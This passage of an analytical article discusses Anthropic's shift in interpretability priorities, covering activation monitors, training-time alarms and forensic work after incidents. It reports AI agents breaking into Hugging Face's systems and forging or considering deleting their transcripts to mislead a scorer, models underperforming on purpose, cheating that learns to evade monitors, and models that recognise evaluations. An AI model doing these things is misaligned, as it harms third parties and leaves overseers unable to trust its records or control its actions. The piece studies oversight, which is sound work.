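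Kaplan still thinks independent monitors can track specific kinds of misconduct, such as escaping a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation, if developers make the monitors stronger as the models grow. The Mythos 5 incident gives this view some support, since a monitor that saw only instructions, actions and results flagged about half of the model's actions. Reading activations should help most where the actions look innocent, such as when a model deliberately underperforms on a research task.

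NLAs take too much compute to run on every conversation. Monitoring every conversation would probably require the arrangement Nanda proposed in 2025, in which probes run all the time and a slower tool checks only what they flag.

Lindsey also wants to catch misbehaviour during training, where an alarm is harder to use safely. Suppose a model cheats on 10 of every 100 training tasks and an internal monitor catches 8. If the developers discard those 8 and reward the other 2, the only cheating they reward is the kind the monitor misses, and over many rounds the model may learn to cheat in that way. It would be safer to use the alarms to find out why the tasks encourage cheating, then fix them. Amodei's 2025 advice against training on interpretability's outputs rests on the same concern.

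### Explaining what went wrong

Another direction is finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey argues that cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions, created a need for forensic investigations and for public explanations that people can follow. Such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which he calls a natural question for interpretability.

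So far, researchers have not been able to answer this question well with the tools. In Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5, the evidence from activations was inconclusive. The main argument for this direction is therefore that the work is needed.

Investigators of a 2026 incident at OpenAI worked without such tools. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a blog post by Henry (2026), describes how researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and the messages the agents had left for one another. The agents had looked into forging, editing or deleting their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. METR found small forgeries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated and could not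 rule out better forgeries it had missed.

Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. A word search is crude evidence that nobody examined the model's internals afterwards, but METR also could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Investigators can read activations after an incident only if the developer keeps the model available or saved the activations at the time.

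The same incident also supports the case for ordinary monitoring. OpenAI wrote that its current chain-of-thought monitor, which was not running then, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

The team also works on the basic science of model cognition and of generalisation, which is how a model applies what it learned in training to other situations. Lindsey wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment. Such predictions could have helped Anthropic when it dropped the impossible tasks from Mythos 5's training, a choice it later called a mistake.

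### What became of the 2027 goal

By late November 2026, the interpretability team's web page described the change under the heading "An evolving approach". Anthropic writes there that its early work mapped the internal mechanisms of models and that it now increasingly applies its methods to real models to understand why they behave as they do. The page features three studies, all from 2026, on the NLA, the global workspace and emotion concepts.

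On the same page, Anthropic says the team aims to explain the behaviour of large language models and to use that understanding to find problems that are hard to see from outside, such as a model whose stated reasoning differs from what it is doing. The stated goal has no date and includes no promise to detect "most" problems. Anthropic seems neither to have repeated Amodei's 2027 goal in 2026 nor to have withdrawn it. The 2027 goal's absence from one page is weak evidence that Anthropic has dropped it, though a visitor would expect to find a current target there.

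Lindsey's window of 6 to 18 months runs from June 2027 to June 2028, which includes the end of 2027. The new priorities may suit the 2027 goal better than the old ones did. Amodei asked for reliable detection, which does not require fully explaining a network, and a monitor for unverbalised misalignment is close to what he described. The shift casts more doubt on his longer-term forecast of an "MRI for AI", which would need a broad picture of a model's abilities and faults.

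Amodei's second essay of autumn 2026 on the pace of AI development, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, appeared on 30 November, three days before Lindsey's update. In it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were following. UA.News says the essay focused mainly on five principles for American legislation, including risk assessments before each new training run, mandatory testing, and independent assessors inside the companies.

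In 2025 Amodei doubted that companies would slow down by themselves. Anthropic has now chosen a six-week delay on its own, but the dates he gave in 2025 implied a gap of years between very powerful AI and a working "MRI" for AI models. UA.News gives stronger safeguards and closer alignment with human values as the reasons for the delay. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz reads Amodei as committed to the view that operational excellence and moderate caution can reduce AI risk to an acceptable level. If that reading is fair, Amodei now expects good practice to provide some of the safety he had wanted from interpretability.

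Kaplan's proposals are consistent with this change in priorities. He wants benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors inside companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model internally to build its successor. IT之家 does not list interpretability among his proposals.

One of Kaplan's figures shows Anthropic's automated misalignment score falling as its pretrained models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He cautioned that the models' growing awareness of being evaluated complicates the comparison. The scores alone don't show how much of the fall comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. Interpretability might help here, since Anthropic's steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 had already partly separated the two.

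### Google DeepMind's reasons and Anthropic's

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal a year earlier, in December 2025. The two teams ended up in similar places, but they explain the move differently:

| | Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Lindsey, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading reason | Researchers should work directly on problems that matter for very powerful AI | Safety work already needs interpretability |
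| Written reasoning | Read it first, and look inside the model if that fails | It may reveal less as models improve |
| Time | Very powerful AI might arrive within two to five years | Research should pay off now or within 6 to 18 months |
| Choice of projects | Measurable progress on a test task, and the team's comparative advantage | Likely effect on safety work |

Google DeepMind was also blunter than Anthropic about the limits of its methods, saying in a line Henry quotes that most of them "struggle on today's important behaviours". Lindsey begins with the demand for the work, although Anthropic's methods had similar limits, and its attribution graphs gave insight on only a minority of prompts.

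Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an outside account, describes how, by 2024 and 2025, teams that mapped the same model were reporting different results. Features also turned out to be vaguer than their labels. One that researchers had taken to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God at all. On this account, the field gave up hope of "One True Technique" because the leading candidate had disappointed it. Anthropic may have changed its priorities both because the method was disappointing and because the need was urgent.

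The two teams probably influenced each other, since the motivating example in Google DeepMind's post was the steering of Sonnet 4.5 by Lindsey's team. Google DeepMind wrote that the pragmatic approach had "already shown itself to be more promising", but it based that judgement on a few cases, the first of which came from a team whose main goal was still full understanding.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to choosing methods by how well they work today. Lindsey's argument about written reasoning partly answers this objection, since Anthropic is putting more work into internal monitors because it expects outputs to become less informative. The risk then lies in the monitors themselves. The easier ones may miss harmful habits that a model cannot put into words, and tracing those habits may need slower mechanistic work.

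### The case for understanding the whole network

Seven weeks before the update, Cammarata had made a new case for full reverse engineering, arguing that researchers can study a network's own neurons and circuits without first training a second model to extract features.

If Cammarata is right, the old agenda was sound and researchers pursued it with the wrong components. Anthropic would then have lowered the priority of full understanding just as an easier route to it appeared. But the evidence for readable neurons is preliminary. Lindsey described the old agenda as decomposing networks into interpretable components. That would cover Cammarata's programme as well as Anthropic's dictionaries, so Anthropic could adopt Cammarata's approach without reversing itself.

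The idea has attracted attention well beyond the field. Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was talking to Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who wrote that the field could "start making alignment into a 'normal science'". Mowshowitz himself thinks the work shows how to approach some useful tasks and makes some others look easier, but gives no reason to expect that interpretability will soon be solved.

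Goodfire does applied work too. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will assess its models from within the company. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Lindsey wants similar monitoring at Anthropic, though at OpenAI outsiders will do it. OpenAI says the assessors can use some of the resources its own researchers have, including model checkpoints and training data. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.
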